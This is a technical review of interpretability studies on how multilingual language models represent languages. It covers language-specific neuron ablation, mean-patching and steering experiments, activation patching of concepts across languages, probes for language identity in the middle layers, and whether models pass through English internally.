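In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deactivated about 0.13% of the neurons in two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral. They had the models summarise news articles and scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. Vicuna's average score over French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Deactivating the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed neither average by more than 0.1.

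Their "neurons" are single rows or columns of any weight matrix, including those in attention, so the 0.13% is not comparable with LAPE's 1%. Their method, Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), measures how far a layer's output moves when one neuron is deleted:

importance of neuron N for text c = ‖ output without N − output with N ‖

The importance of a feed-forward neuron j for a single token is |gⱼuⱼ| times the length of row j of W₂. PLND keeps a neuron for French if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in a French corpus.

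This rule does not compare French with other languages, so a neuron that matters for all text would qualify. The summarisation result therefore shows that the selected neurons are important, but not that they are specific to a language. The random control does not show specificity either, because PLND chooses neurons with large effects and most random neurons have small ones. A stricter control would delete neurons that are equally influential in a different language.

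The later experiments in the same paper do compare languages. Zhao and colleagues deactivated the selected neurons in parts of the network and recorded the change for English and for the average of the other languages. These are the results for Mistral:

| Where the neurons are off | Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 layers | Reading comprehension | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle layers | Reading comprehension | −3.9 | −8.7 |
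| Last 3 layers | Reading comprehension | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Everywhere except attention in the middle layers | School mathematics | +0.2 | −8.0 |
| Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers | Commonsense questions | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Last 3 layers | Summarisation | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The first row is good evidence that some early neurons help the model read languages other than English. It probably overstates the effect, because Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between the stages by looking for a large loss on the Chinese version of this test and a small loss on the English version. When they counted six layers as early, the Chinese score fell from 64.3 to 54.9, but when they counted four, it fell only to 61.8.

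The last row contrasts with the near-total collapse in summarisation. For that row, Zhao and colleagues switched off neurons in three layers instead of all 32, and left on those associated with English. Much of the collapse must therefore have come from switching off neurons in earlier layers, neurons shared with English, or the two together. In a separate test on mathematics, leaving on the neurons shared with English reduced the loss in other languages from 8.0 points to 6.1.

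### The replacement value and the damage per neuron

Zero can be the wrong value for testing a language neuron. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares zeroing with mean-patching, in this case replacing each neuron's value with its average over the other languages. The damage is the rise in negative log-likelihood, in nats, on Wikipedia text in the neurons' own language. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the overlap method's counts covering only single-language neurons:

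| Language | LAPE: neurons | Zeroed | Mean-patched | Overlap method: neurons | Zeroed | Mean-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
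| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Zeroing the 188 English neurons raises English perplexity by about 1%, while mean-patching them, which sets them to their average values on other languages, multiplies it by 4.3. Most of these neurons are already close to zero on English text, so zeroing them changes little, whereas mean-patching gives later layers a signal that the text is not English. If the researchers had only zeroed the neurons, they would have concluded that English has no important neurons of its own.

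They describe this gap as peculiar to English, but the Spanish damage also grows elevenfold and the French damage fourfold. The Spanish increase is odd because the Spanish neurons average almost zero (−0.01) on other languages, so the two interventions should be nearly the same for most of them. A small minority of the 616 neurons, whose averages on other languages are far from zero, probably causes most of the damage.

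Chinese looks unimportant in the table only because the overlap method assigns most Chinese neurons to groups of languages. Mean-patching the 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raises the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

The paper's main claim is that intervening on the neurons its overlap method selects does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as intervening on LAPE's. That figure is an average over the seven languages, using mean-patching. With zeroing, it falls to about 2.4. Mean-patching suits the overlap method, which selects neurons for having different values in different languages.

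Patching also shifts these neurons further than others, which could by itself increase the damage. To test this, the researchers took random neurons from the same layers and shifted each by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart. This caused an average damage of 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and the damage from the random neurons was the same in the target language as in other languages. The damage therefore depends far more on which neurons are shifted than on how far they are shifted.

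Dividing the damage by the number of neurons also wrongly assumes that it adds up evenly. The researchers split their single-language neurons into those LAPE also selects and those it misses. Mean-patching the first group does an average of 0.265 nats of damage in the target language, and mean-patching the second does 0.295. Patching both at once does 1.198, more than twice the sum of the two. One likely reason is that when only some of the neurons are patched, the rest still carry enough information about the language. A small effect from switching off a few neurons is therefore weak evidence that they do nothing.

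### Forcing a language on

If these neurons help to determine the output language, giving them the values they usually have on French should make the model write French. Kojima and colleagues tested this with no prompt at all, only the marker that begins a text. They fixed the 2,000 neurons they had selected for a language at their median values on that language, generated 100 texts, and identified each text's language with an automatic classifier. The table gives the percentage of texts in the intended language:

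| Language | BLOOM-1b7: before | After | Llama2-7b: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| German | 0 | 86 | 0 | 23 |
| French | 13 | 98 | 2 | 7 |
| Spanish | 18 | 97 | 1 | 35 |
| Chinese | 6 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Japanese | 0 | 97 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 12.3 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 35.7 |

The BLOOM result is striking because its developers did not deliberately include German or Japanese in its training data, though some text in those languages probably got in by accident. Llama2-7b responds much less, and English, which it already wrote 83% of the time, raises its average. For the other five languages, the share rises from about 1% to 25%. Part of the difference between the models may be that 2,000 neurons are 0.45% of the units in BLOOM-1b7 but 0.15% of those in Llama2-7b.

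Both the high and the low neurons in Kojima and colleagues' selection affect which language the model produces. In BLOOM-1b7, forcing on only the high group produces Chinese 1% of the time, while forcing on only the low group produces it 89% of the time. For German, the high group alone succeeds 60% of the time, the low group alone never does, and both together succeed 86% of the time.

A text can count as Spanish even if it is poorly written. One printed Spanish example, from the smallest XGLM model, is little more than a list of South American countries, several of them repeated. Forcing on more neurons generally raises the share of texts in the target language, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Beyond that, the text deteriorates and eventually collapses.

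Translation is a harder test because the output has to keep the meaning of the input. Kojima and colleagues asked for a translation from English into "a target language", without naming one, and forced one language's neurons on. This time Llama2-7b responded more strongly than BLOOM-1b7. Its share of answers in German rose from 0% to 66%, in Spanish from 4% to 77% and in Chinese from 1% to 76%. The answers were also actual translations, and the German BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. BLOOM-1b7 reached 56% for German but 21% or less for the other four languages, and its BLEU scores stayed below 3. It often repeated the English source or wrote something unrelated. In Llama2-7b, the neurons can therefore select the language in which the model expresses a meaning it already has. BLOOM-1b7 could produce the languages but seems to have been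 unable to translate when instructed to.

Naming the language in the prompt mostly overrides the effect of forcing neurons on. When the prompt asks Llama2-7b for German, forcing the Spanish neurons produces Spanish 1% of the time. Forcing the German neurons on the same prompt raises the share of German only from 96% to 99%, and lowers BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. Fixing neurons at constant values therefore makes the output worse even when the language is right, presumably because it removes their normal variation from word to word. The one exception is when the prompt asks for Japanese, where forcing the Chinese neurons makes the model write Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues connect this with the larger overlap between the two languages' neurons in this model.

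Tang and colleagues used the same idea to make LLaMA-2 answer in the language of the question, because it often answers in English instead. They raised the activation of that language's neurons to its usual average. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the average over six languages rose from 70% to 96%. The average quality score rose only from 3.79 to 3.95, and the score for Vietnamese fell slightly.

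Switching a model out of English seems to require a different kind of neuron, one with a negative average value on English text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports experiments that steered Llama-3.1-8B from English into six other languages and back. The researchers set the source language's neurons to their average values on other languages, and the target language's neurons to their usual values for that language. They then compared sets of English neurons by how often the output was in the intended language. LAPE's 61 English neurons worked 97% of the time for switching into English but only 1% of the time for switching out of it. Neurons with negative averages on English worked 75% of the time for switching out, and a subset as small as the group with positive averages did just as well. Switching into English is an easier test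 because these models tend to write English by default.

### Relevance-selected neurons and comprehension tests

Perplexity and output language both concern the text a model produces. Multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring understanding, and the LAPE neurons of LLaMA-2 7B hardly affect scores on them. Le and Li compared the neurons selected by LAPE and by their own method, CRANE, with random sets of the same size.

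CRANE begins with the model's output score and shares it out backwards through the layers, so that each neuron receives a portion called its relevance. Le and Li calculate a neuron's relevance for many texts in each language and then its *kurtosis*, which is high when a distribution has rare extreme values:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

R is the neuron's relevance, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A neuron counts as Vietnamese if its kurtosis, relative to other neurons in its layer, is high on Vietnamese and low on the other languages. Such a neuron therefore contributes a lot to a few Vietnamese texts and little to most.

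The tests were an English exam on many subjects (MMLU), a similar Chinese one (C-Eval) and a Vietnamese reading test (Belebele). All have four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The last column is Le and Li's specificity score, which is high when the target language loses much of its accuracy and no other language loses much:

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Specificity score |
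|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | |
| LAPE, English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.475 |
| Random, English budget | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 0.127 |
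| Random, Chinese budget | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese budget | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 0.060 |

Zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons leaves Vietnamese accuracy near chance, so they clearly matter for the task. The evidence that they are specific to Vietnamese is weaker, because zeroing them also removes about half of the above-chance accuracy in English and two-thirds in Chinese.

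The English set is even less specific. Switching it off removes 53% of the model's above-chance accuracy in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. On the English and Chinese tests, it has almost the same effect as the Vietnamese set. Both sets may contain many neurons that every language needs, and losing them may do the most harm to weaker languages such as Vietnamese, which made up less than 0.1% of LLaMA-2's training data. If so, a large loss in a weak language does not show that the neurons are specific to it. The evidence would be more convincing if each set harmed its own language and spared the other.

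The Chinese results go against the method. The paper's summary of these results says CRANE beats the random baseline in every setting, but for Chinese CRANE scores 0.078 and random selection scores 0.153. Switching off CRANE's Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese test score by 1.6 points and the Vietnamese one by 3.8, while switching off the random set lowers the Chinese one by 3.0. The tests also differ across the three languages, so a difference between reading comprehension and exam knowledge could look like a difference between Vietnamese and English.

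The results for written answers differ from those for multiple choice. Zeroing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowers the score for Chinese answers from 2.37 to 1.47 on a ten-point scale, although it barely affected the exam. Zeroing its Vietnamese neurons lowers the score for Vietnamese answers only from 1.93 to 1.71, but for English answers from 3.23 to 2.13. The model's answers were poor to begin with, so the scores had little room to fall. That may also be why zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons did no harm here, when Tang and colleagues had found a large loss in the 70-billion-parameter model.

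The Vietnamese set looks more specific in the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, where Le and Li zeroed the same neurons without selecting them again. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, while English fell by 2.9 points and Chinese by 2.2. Scores for written answers fell from 7.0 to 4.9 in Vietnamese, from 6.8 to 5.5 in Chinese and from 8.0 to 7.9 in English. There is no random baseline for the chat model, so it is hard to say how much of these drops would also have occurred after zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

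### Trying to help weaker languages

If language-specific neurons store a model's knowledge of a language, adjusting them might improve its performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. They trained each model on a task in English, then tested it on the same task in languages for which it had been given no examples. During the test, they set each of the target language's neurons to a fixed value: its average, 90th percentile or 10th percentile on Wikipedia text in that language, or zero.

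One task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The largest gain in the main comparison was 0.6 points, for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo. Most interventions made no difference or made results worse. Training only the English neurons, the target-language neurons or both did not help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

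On XQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, a few gains were larger. Setting neurons to their average raised Llama 3.1's Chinese score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, from 77.5 to 80.7. But these neurons came from a second selection method, and the same treatment reduced Mistral Nemo's Vietnamese score from 74.6 to 43.3, so the gains are too erratic to be useful.

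Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting neurons to zero raises perplexity without significantly reducing task performance. That describes XNLI well, but not XQuAD:

| LAPE neurons zeroed | XNLI: before | After | XQuAD: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 64.1 | 49.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 45.0 |
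| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 51.7 |

They suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so fixing their values destroys information the task needs. This fits the harm done by forcing the neurons to constant values, but they did not examine what else the neurons respond to. Polysemanticity also cannot fully explain the XNLI results, because most interventions on LAPE neurons did little harm there.

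Zhao and colleagues did improve the base version of Mistral by training only its PLND neurons on 400 Wikipedia documents in one language. Average scores over four tasks rose from 32.7 to 34.9 for Vietnamese and from 25.6 to 28.5 for Thai, while training random neurons did not help. This is compatible with Mondal and colleagues' result, because they supplied only English examples of the task, while Zhao and colleagues supplied new text in the target language. However, English gained 3.5 points from the documents in other languages, more than any of those languages did. If each neuron belonged to only one language, training on Thai should have done little for English.

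### Controlling the output or understanding the input

Much of this evidence fits the view that many language-specific neurons control which language the model writes in, and matter less for what it understands. The most direct example comes from Tang and colleagues, who asked LLaMA-2 70B in Spanish how to manage time better, with its Spanish neurons switched off and its Chinese neurons switched on. The model gave sensible advice in Chinese, apart from an English "Time" at the start, so it had read the question without its Spanish neurons. This is a single example, but unlike most of the experiments, it tests reading a language separately from writing it.

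The sizes of the effects support the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean-patching the overlap method's neurons multiplies perplexity in the target language by about 3.3 on average. Accuracy on the Belebele reading test, which covers all seven languages, falls by only 4.9 points from 47.0%, or 22% of the accuracy above chance, and accuracy in the other languages does not fall on average. Accuracy in school mathematics, for which the model must write out its working in the target language, falls by 9.4 points. Patching LAPE's neurons lowers accuracy by 2.8 points in reading and 7.0 in mathematics. The difference between the tasks is especially large for Japanese, where patching LAPE's neurons lowers accuracy by 6.2 points in reading and 23.6 in mathematics.

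Even the reading test depends partly on the model's ability to produce the language. The researchers calculated the probability the model gave to the text of each answer and took the highest, rather than asking it to name an option. A model that had become worse at predicting Japanese could therefore understand the passage and still choose the wrong answer, so the 4.9-point drop may overstate the loss of understanding. XNLI, with its three fixed labels, depends less on producing the language, and zeroing LAPE neurons lowered the score on it by 1.5 points or less.

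The main evidence on the other side comes from early layers. When Zhao and colleagues deactivated neurons in Mistral's first six layers, reading comprehension in other languages fell by 7.4 points, compared with only 1.0 for the last three layers. Some neurons near the input therefore do seem to be needed for reading a language. LAPE finds few neurons there in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the first four layers of BLOOM, so the neurons it selects in those models should affect writing more than reading. The division should be less clear in LLaMA-2, where more than a quarter of the selected neurons are in the first quarter of the layers. Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons in all layers together, so their results cannot show whether the early ones are used for reading or writing.

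## Probing and patching the shared middle layers

Most models have few language-specific neurons in their middle layers. Researchers study what these layers represent by comparing the residual stream vectors of sentences and their translations, copying vectors from one run of a model into another, and training classifiers to identify a text's language from its vectors. The comparisons and the copying suggest that languages share representations of concepts in these layers, but the classifiers can still identify the language.

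### How similar translations are

Tang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 70B translations of the same questions, turned each text into one vector per layer, and averaged the similarity between translations over all pairs of languages. Similarity rose in the early layers and fell towards the end, roughly the reverse of the pattern for language-specific neurons.

A common measure of similarity is the *cosine*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high cosine between translations proves little by itself, because unrelated sentences can have one too. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines for two models that take both images and text, using 4,146 image descriptions translated into ten languages.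 Unrelated descriptions in different languages had an average cosine of 0.65 in one model and 0.81 in the other. The averages for real translations were only 0.18 and 0.09 higher, respectively.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how similarly each layer represents a sentence and its translation, then subtracted the similarity of unrelated sentences at that layer. They used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and four models: Llama-2, Llama-3, the mostly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. Translations were more alike than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, and this held for BLOOM too.

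### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Similar vectors could be a by-product that the model never uses. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* with *activation patching*, copying internal activations from one run of a model into another to see what information they carry. In each prompt, they gave the model five words with translations, then a sixth word without one. For example, after five English–French pairs and the English word "cloud", the model should continue with "nuage".

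In their first experiment, one prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and a second asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They took the vector of the first prompt's last token after a given layer and put it in the same place in the run on the second prompt. They repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts with different words. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

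| Layer of the copied vector | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without copying |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At layer 12, the last token's vector already determines that the answer should be in Italian but does not yet contain the word's meaning. The model therefore computes the output language before the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recall facts.

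The middle row shows the language changing while the concept stays the same. To change the concept alone, the researchers instead copied the vector at the last token of the word to be translated, replacing the one for "lemon" with the one for "book" at a chosen layer and all later layers. If the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". Starting later did not have this effect, because the prompt's last token had already received the necessary information from "lemon".

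Two explanations were still possible. The vector might contain a concept that the model can express in any language, or it might contain a specifically German version of the concept, with a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues distinguished them by averaging. Suppose that the vector for concept C in language ℓ is a sum of two parts:

z = z_C + z_ℓ

The average over k languages is then

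z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

Averaging preserves the concept part and blurs only the language part. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would be an incoherent mixture, and translation should get worse.

They averaged the vectors for the same concept from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and five different output languages. Inserting the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over prompts with different example words but the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the gain did not come simply from smoothing out differences between prompts. Five other models also improved with averaging, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B.

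The five input languages included Chinese, the language of the answer, so part of the gain could have come from the Chinese word itself. A second test is less open to this objection. The researchers inserted averaged vectors into a prompt that asks for a word's definition and compared the model's definitions with dictionary ones. For definitions in French, none of the vectors in the average came from French words. The French definitions were still about as good as when the model saw the word itself, or better.

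This is strong evidence against a separate procedure for each language pair, at least for the simple, mostly easy-to-picture concepts in the tests. It doesn't rule out weaker links between concept and language. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that have no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Language identity in every layer

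Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that it is easy to tell from the middle layers which language a text is in. This should be hard if those layers contained only concepts. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the token vectors in each sentence, then averaged the sentence vectors in each language to get that language's *centroid*. In a layer without language information, the three versions of a sentence should be equally far from a given centroid.

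At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% to 99% of the sentences in each language were nearest to their own language's centroid. The share did not dip in the middle of the network, and was above 99.6% for every language in layers 9 to 15. The lowest figure for any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. With transcripts of TED talks, the lowest was 92%, for French in layer 3.

Martins and Dunn also trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the sentence vectors, using 5,000 sentences per language and holding back a fifth for testing. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language, and has a maximum of 1. The average over all languages was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

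A distinctive script probably helps. Thai, whose script no other language in the data uses, scored at least 0.99 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares Devanagari with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77. But Portuguese and Spanish both scored at least 0.93 in every layer, even though they share a script and much of their vocabulary.

Another of their experiments shows that the token embeddings can explain at most part of this language information. They collected about 70 sentences that are identical in Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French before each one and examined only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence. After a French sentence, 15% of the ambiguous sentences were nearest to the French centroid in layer 1, compared with about 99% or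 more in layers 5 to 10. The words of the ambiguous sentences had not changed, so attention must have brought in the language information from the preceding sentence.

The same experiment shows that distance to a centroid depends on more than language. In layer 15, every ambiguous sentence was nearest to the French centroid, even when it followed a Portuguese or Spanish sentence. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches and the ambiguous sentences from news reports, so the difference in text type may have affected the distances.

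Martins and Dunn studied only one small model, but language identity is just as easy to recover in others. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear classifiers identified the language with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the embeddings, across six models and five languages. More complex classifiers were less than one percentage point more accurate on average.

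Averaging over a sentence's tokens may exaggerate how clear the signal is for a single token, because it cancels differences between words and leaves what they have in common. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. These experiments therefore show that language identity is present in the middle layers, but an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it there.

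### A concept plus a language offset

The two sets of results are compatible if a vector consists of a concept part and a language offset, as in the formula above. Suppose the first two numbers in a vector represent the concept, with (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat, and the third is +3 for English and −3 for French. The English mean is then (0.5, 0.5, 3) and the French mean is (0.5, 0.5, −3).

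| Word | Vector | After subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 3) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1, 3) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| chien | (1, 0, −3) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| chat | (0, 1, −3) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Words cluster by language, since "dog" is 1.4 units from "cat" but 6 from "chien". A classifier can always identify the language from the third number alone. Yet subtracting each language's mean gives "dog" and "chien" the same vector. Averaging the two original vectors gives (1, 0, 0), which represents the concept of a dog without indicating a language. Dumas and colleagues' averaging relies on this effect.

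If the languages instead shared nothing and each of the four words had its own dimension, a classifier could still identify the language perfectly. But after subtracting each language's mean, "dog" would be (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and "chien" would be (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), which are orthogonal. Comparing translations after subtracting the means can therefore show whether the languages share concepts, while the classifier's accuracy can't.

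If the offset were ±0.3 instead of ±3, "dog" would be closer to "chien" (0.6 units) than to "cat" (1.4), and every word would still be nearest to its own language's centroid. Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the major factor organising the vectors, but their centroid test would give the same result if meaning mattered more than language.

When Zheng and colleagues subtracted each language's mean, the average cosine between unrelated descriptions fell almost to zero in both models. The gap between translations and unrelated descriptions grew from 0.18 to 0.66 in one model and from 0.09 to 0.69 in the other. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) had already found that different languages occupy distinct regions of the vector space, and that in middle layers these regions are similar once shifted by the languages' means. If translations coincided after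 the subtraction, the gap should approach 1 with many unrelated concepts. It would be 2 in the worked example because "dog" and "cat" become exact opposites. The measured gaps are below 1 because real translations keep some differences that a single offset per language does not capture.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the offset's size. If all the vectors in the first of Zheng and colleagues' models were equally long, about two-thirds of a vector's squared length would be common to all the texts, about a quarter would vary from one description to another, and only about 7% would come from the language offset. The offset can still separate languages cleanly because it points the same way in every sentence of a language, while differences in meaning are spread over many directions.

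In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested the sum more directly with questions about capital cities. They mixed a model's vectors for the same question in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, in different proportions. If the parts add up as in the formula, every mixture contains the full concept of Ottawa and only the language varies. Accuracy with the mixed vectors generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages.

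Interventions on the offset show that models use it to choose the output language. Zheng and colleagues shifted one model's vectors towards the English mean in an intermediate layer while the model described images in Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese. A shift of 0.3% of a vector's length made the model answer in English every time, and it still mentioned about half of the objects in the pictures. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses the same kind of offset to steer text models. It calculates each language's offset at each layer by subtracting the average over all languages from that language's average vector.

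In the upper layers, though, it is harder to change the language without losing content. After switching the language to English in the intermediate layer, Zheng and colleagues applied the opposite shift in the upper layers. The original language returned in 70% to 100% of answers, but the share of objects mentioned fell from 52% to 8%. By the upper layers, the model had presumably begun turning the content into English words, so changing only the language signal no longer produced a usable description.

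### Why the offset may need few neurons

An offset could explain how the middle layers retain information about the language with so few specialised neurons. Once an early layer adds the offset to the residual stream, it persists there, so the middle layers don't have to compute it again.

Neurons that process concepts can be unaffected by the language of a word. In the worked example, a neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0) gives 1 for both "dog" and "chien". LAPE would not select it because it is equally active in both languages. A neuron with weights (0, 0, −1) gives 3 for every French word and −3 for every English one, so LAPE would label it French. A model needs neurons of this second kind to identify the input language and to turn concepts into the words of one language, which it does mostly near its first and last layers.

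This explanation is an inference from how the residual stream works, and none of the studies described here tests it. A direct test would switch off the language-specific neurons in the early layers and measure whether the offset in the middle layers shrinks. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) partly fits the explanation, because it locates language information in a small set of the residual stream's dimensions. But many neurons could write to those dimensions, so this does not show that few neurons are involved.

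The middle layers also seem to do more than pass the offset along. Every layer adds to the stream, so an offset of constant size would become a smaller share of the vector unless something added to it. Many neurons whose activity differs slightly between languages could do this together without any of them passing LAPE's cut-off. The ambiguous Portuguese and Spanish sentences show that attention also contributes, which a search limited to feed-forward neurons would miss.

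### Is the shared space English?

Concepts shared across languages may still favor one language. A model trained mostly on English might translate everything into English internally, or it might use concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Most of the evidence on this question comes from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

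*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English text. The model was given tasks with one-word answers, such as translating the French "fleur" ("flower") into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. Llama-2 therefore seemed to pass through English while translating between two other languages.

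Schut and colleagues found the same tendency in longer texts. They had four larger models write sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the logit lens before the model produced the word. For Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make their important choices of meaning in a space centred on English.

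Wendler and colleagues interpret their results more cautiously. They measured how closely Llama-2's vectors align with its output-token vectors, on a scale where 100% is the typical alignment among the token vectors. In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment was about 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English in the decoded output. The logit lens therefore misses much of a middle-layer vector. They propose that the model works with concepts, and that English words appear first because their output vectors are closer to those concepts.

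The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose the output vector for "dog" is (2, 0, 0) and the one for "chien" is (1, 0, −0.3), with a larger concept component for "dog" because the model was trained on more English. For the French vector (1, 0, −3), the dot product is 2 with "dog" and 1.9 with "chien", so the logit lens shows the English word even though the offset is French. If a late layer doubles the offset to −6, the score for "chien" rises to 2.8 and it becomes the top prediction. The model never translates anything into English in this example.

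Different ways of reading the same vectors disagree in practice. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a probe that learns where each language's vectors lie in a layer and reports which language a new vector most resembles. Across a range of models, the logit lens showed more English than the other probe did. The difference was especially clear in Llama-3.1, where the other probe already favoured the language of the task in the third quarter of the layers. The two methods seem to pick up different parts of the vector. The logit lens shows which words lie closest to it, while the other probe depends more on the offset. A third method, the tuned lens, also showed little English. This is weaker evidence against a detour through English, because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, which could hide an English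 stage.

The apparent internal language also changes with the training data. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2's middle-layer vectors are closer to Chinese words even when the input is English. BLOOM has no clear internal language, and the tokens closest to its middle-layer vectors are often meaningless symbols. Translations of the same text still have similar vectors in those layers, so a model can have a shared space without using English, or any other single language, as an intermediate step.

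To compare how central different languages are, Tang and colleagues moved all the vectors to one language's mean and then measured how similar translations were. In LLaMA-2 70B, similarity was highest with the English mean, while in BLOOM several languages, including English and Chinese, scored highly. If they used cosine similarity, a language with a longer mean vector would score higher automatically, so English's high score in LLaMA-2 may not be purely a sign of English dominance.

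Grammar gives another reason to doubt that the shared space consists of English words. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. The researchers trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties such as plural or past tense, then found the *sparse features* (directions meant to stand for one concept each) that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was important in all 15 languages with grammatical gender, which English hardly marks outside its pronouns.

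Removing all the features that at least two languages shared lowered the Llama-3 classifiers' accuracy to 61% on average, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it almost as far, to 64%. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the model's common language may be concepts instead of English words, though they expect these concepts to be biased towards English. Their method may favour shared features, because they used mostly English text to find them and could have missed features specific to other languages.

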